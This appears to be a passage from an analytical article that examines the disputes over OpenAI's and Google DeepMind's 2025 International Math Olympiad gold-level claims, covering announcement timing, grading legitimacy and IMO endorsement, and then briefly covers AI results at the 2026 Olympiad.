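Mikhail Samin then posted on X that OpenAI had announced before the closing *ceremony*. He also quoted the "rude and inappropriate" remark from a Problem 6 coordinator, evidently Myers. Samin may have misread Myers, or he may have been repeating what he heard from the friend he credited for another part of the story.

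In *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Benj Edwards of Ars Technica gave the claim that OpenAI announced before the ceremony more authority than it had. He reported that an IMO coordinator had told Samin this, and that it contradicted Brown, but Samin hadn't attributed the timing to the coordinator in his post. Edwards also quoted the coordinator as saying that OpenAI "wasn't one of the AI companies that cooperated with the IMO", but those are Samin's words. Myers had written, more cautiously, that he didn't think OpenAI was among those companies. Unless Samin had also heard from a second coordinator, Edwards mistook Samin's summary for a coordinator's testimony.

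The mistake made the accusation much more serious, because Edwards's version implied that Brown had given a false account of what OpenAI did, while Myers had complained of bad manners. A copy of the article on another site carries no correction, but Ars Technica may have corrected the original after the copy was made.

Other writers got the order right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, placed the announcement after the ceremony and before the party. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that it came right after the closing ceremonies. Both may have relied on Brown, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from the post's number and from Ragavan.

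### Whether OpenAI could call it gold

DeepMind's people also objected to the claim itself. Thang Luong told TechCrunch that the IMO organisers have their own grading guideline, and that an evaluation without it "could not make any claim about gold-medal" performance. The IMO doesn't publish its mark schemes, so OpenAI's three former medalists can't have used that guideline unless someone leaked it.

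Myers and Buzzard had taken a similar position in Jiang's thread in June, before there were any results to dispute. Myers wanted coordinators to do the marking, and thought that a model which made many attempts should select which ones to submit itself and keep them to a length that a person might write. Buzzard agreed that the model should submit one solution, rather than have its developers pick from a hundred, and that the developers shouldn't do the marking.

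The secrecy of the mark scheme probably matters less than Luong suggested. The scheme is most useful for grading incomplete solutions, and OpenAI claimed only complete ones. A former medalist can usually tell whether a proof is complete without knowing how the IMO awards partial credit.

But if a coordinator had taken off one point for a poorly justified step in any of the five proofs, OpenAI's score would have fallen to silver.

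The model's strange prose made such a deduction more likely. One member of Jiang's forum couldn't understand the proofs and thought the score would depend on "how charitable the grader is". A commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* wrote about messy proofs in general, saying that coordinators can mark a clean, standard solution quickly but need a consistent rule for how many points to deduct when part of an argument is missing. OpenAI's graders could be strict, but they had no way of knowing that rule.

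Readers who examined the published proofs mostly judged them favorably. Another commenter on the same post read the solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected both OpenAI and Google to get full marks on all three, but noted that OpenAI's solution to Problem 4 spent a lot of time going round in circles. Another reader looked at some of the proofs and considered those complete apart from OpenAI's odd language. The first reader hadn't gone through Problem 3, which is usually one of the two hardest on the paper, so this was a useful check but not a full regrading.

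Problem 1 shows why the clumsy style of OpenAI's model needn't have made its proofs fail. A fixed number of straight lines must cover a triangular grid of dots, and the problem asks how many of them can be "sunny", meaning they don't run horizontally, vertically or along the grid's diagonal. The answer is zero, one or three. The commenters thought that OpenAI's model had taken the route most students would, which is to reduce every case to a triangle with three dots on a side and check directly that two sunny lines won't work. Graders who have seen this argument many times can follow it even when it is badly written. Google's model took a less intuitive route that ruled out two sunny lines more neatly.

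Luong's rule would also exclude too much, because it would forbid gold-level claims for proofs that a computer had checked line by line. Harmonic claimed gold-level performance because Lean had verified its proofs, without using the IMO's guideline. Myers himself thought that formal proofs were easier to mark, as long as the only possible scores were zero and seven and the developers had stated the problems correctly.

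Wei claimed "gold medal-level performance", and OpenAI had fairly good grounds for that claim. The company could show five proofs that qualified people considered complete, and anyone who disagreed could look for a mistake. But it couldn't show that coordinators would have awarded all 35 points. Edwards reported that OpenAI also planned to publish its grading rubrics. The rubrics would have helped outsiders judge how strict the medalists had been, but not whether the IMO would have been stricter.

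### What the IMO vouched for

Before OpenAI announced its result, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in the organisers' closing-day statement that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind AI results, including how much computation was used, whether humans were involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that correct proofs are valid, whether students or AI models produce them.

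The statement refers to an event "later this morning", so its writers must have prepared it hours before Wei's post. Dolinar was talking about the companies the IMO had invited, but his reasoning also supports OpenAI on the mathematics, because skipping the official process doesn't make a correct proof wrong. It doesn't support OpenAI or the invited companies on how their models reached their answers.

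Two days later, Dolinar went further for DeepMind, confirming its score in the announcement by Luong and Lockhart. He wrote that the company had "reached the much-desired milestone" and called its solutions astonishing in many respects. This confirmation from the head of the IMO gave DeepMind an advantage over OpenAI. It also let Hassabis claim the first "official" gold-level grading, after OpenAI had already claimed the first gold-level score.

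The word "milestone" was generous, coming from someone who had just said that the IMO couldn't check for human help. A milestone in AI depends on what the system did by itself, and Luong and Lockhart acknowledged that the coordinators saw only the answers.

Some graders doubted that even the marking should be called official. Ragavan wrote that claims that AI solutions were "officially graded" were "misrepresentations at best". He distinguished consulting a couple of individual coordinators from grading through channels that all the official personnel had endorsed, including the leaders of problem setting and coordination. He named no company, but he published this the day after DeepMind's announcement, and "officially graded" matches DeepMind's wording.

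Similarly, *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* was sceptical of claims that coordinators had verified results. The coordinator argued that the quick checks companies sought at the closing party were nothing like real coordination, which involves a mark scheme and consultation among graders. The coordinator also noted that companies can keep bad results to themselves, whereas the IMO publishes a student's zero.

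These objections may not apply fully to DeepMind. Luong and Lockhart wrote that coordinators had used the same criteria as for students, and Dolinar's confirmation makes it hard to believe that the grading amounted to a few favours at a party. The leaked chat is a further hint, since it suggests that people knew DeepMind's result on the morning before the party, though they might have known only DeepMind's own estimate. Neither Dolinar nor the company said how many coordinators read the proofs or whether the problem captains took part. DeepMind's score was better certified than OpenAI's, but it isn't clear that it went through every check a student's score did.

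Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medalist, was more concerned with how companies ran their tests. He wrote on Mastodon that what an AI can do depends on the testing method, and he declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods a company hadn't disclosed in advance. As an example, Riehl wrote in Scientific American that AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge best. She compared this to students working separately and then meeting to choose an answer, which would probably raise their scores too if the rules allowed it.

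Both leading systems worked on many lines of reasoning in parallel. Brown told Reuters that OpenAI's run was "very expensive" but wouldn't give a figure. Coordinators couldn't have learned the cost from the proofs, so official grading wouldn't have answered Tao's objection.

Edwards wrote on 21 July that OpenAI's announcement had prompted DeepMind to bring forward results it had prepared for 28 July. That fits Dolinar's remark that cooperating companies had permission to publish that day, but it does not establish whether DeepMind asked for the earlier date or the IMO offered it.

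### The 2026 Olympiad

The next IMO ran from 10 to 20 July 2026 in Shanghai, with 666 contestants, according to the Mathematical Association of America's news release *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). AI companies again published their results quickly. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported on 22 July that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) had scored 42 out of 42 with its model dots-note-3.0. Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system the same day. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) described the two companies as the first AI labs to announce their scores.

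Xiaohongshu presented its result as official, telling AFP that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process". InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the AFP story, reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during the test and that the solutions went to the IMO organisers for grading.

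If that description is accurate, the 2026 arrangements met some of the demands that Myers and Ragavan made a year earlier. But the description comes from a company with a perfect score to promote, and InternetUA quotes nobody from the IMO. The article also doesn't explain how the organisers could enforce the ban on human help. Dolinar had said in 2025 that the IMO couldn't check for such help.

It is also unclear whether the IMO set a publication date. InternetUA mentions a deadline for submitting solutions but none for releasing results. Xiaohongshu and Huawei announced their results within two days of the Olympiad's end, much sooner than the one-week wait coordinators had wanted in 2025. They may well have had permission.

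Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four leading models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and reported on LinkedIn that each had scored 42. InternetUA doesn't report who marked their proofs. A publication date agreed between the IMO and the AI companies wouldn't have bound Das, since he could run the test and announce the scores himself.
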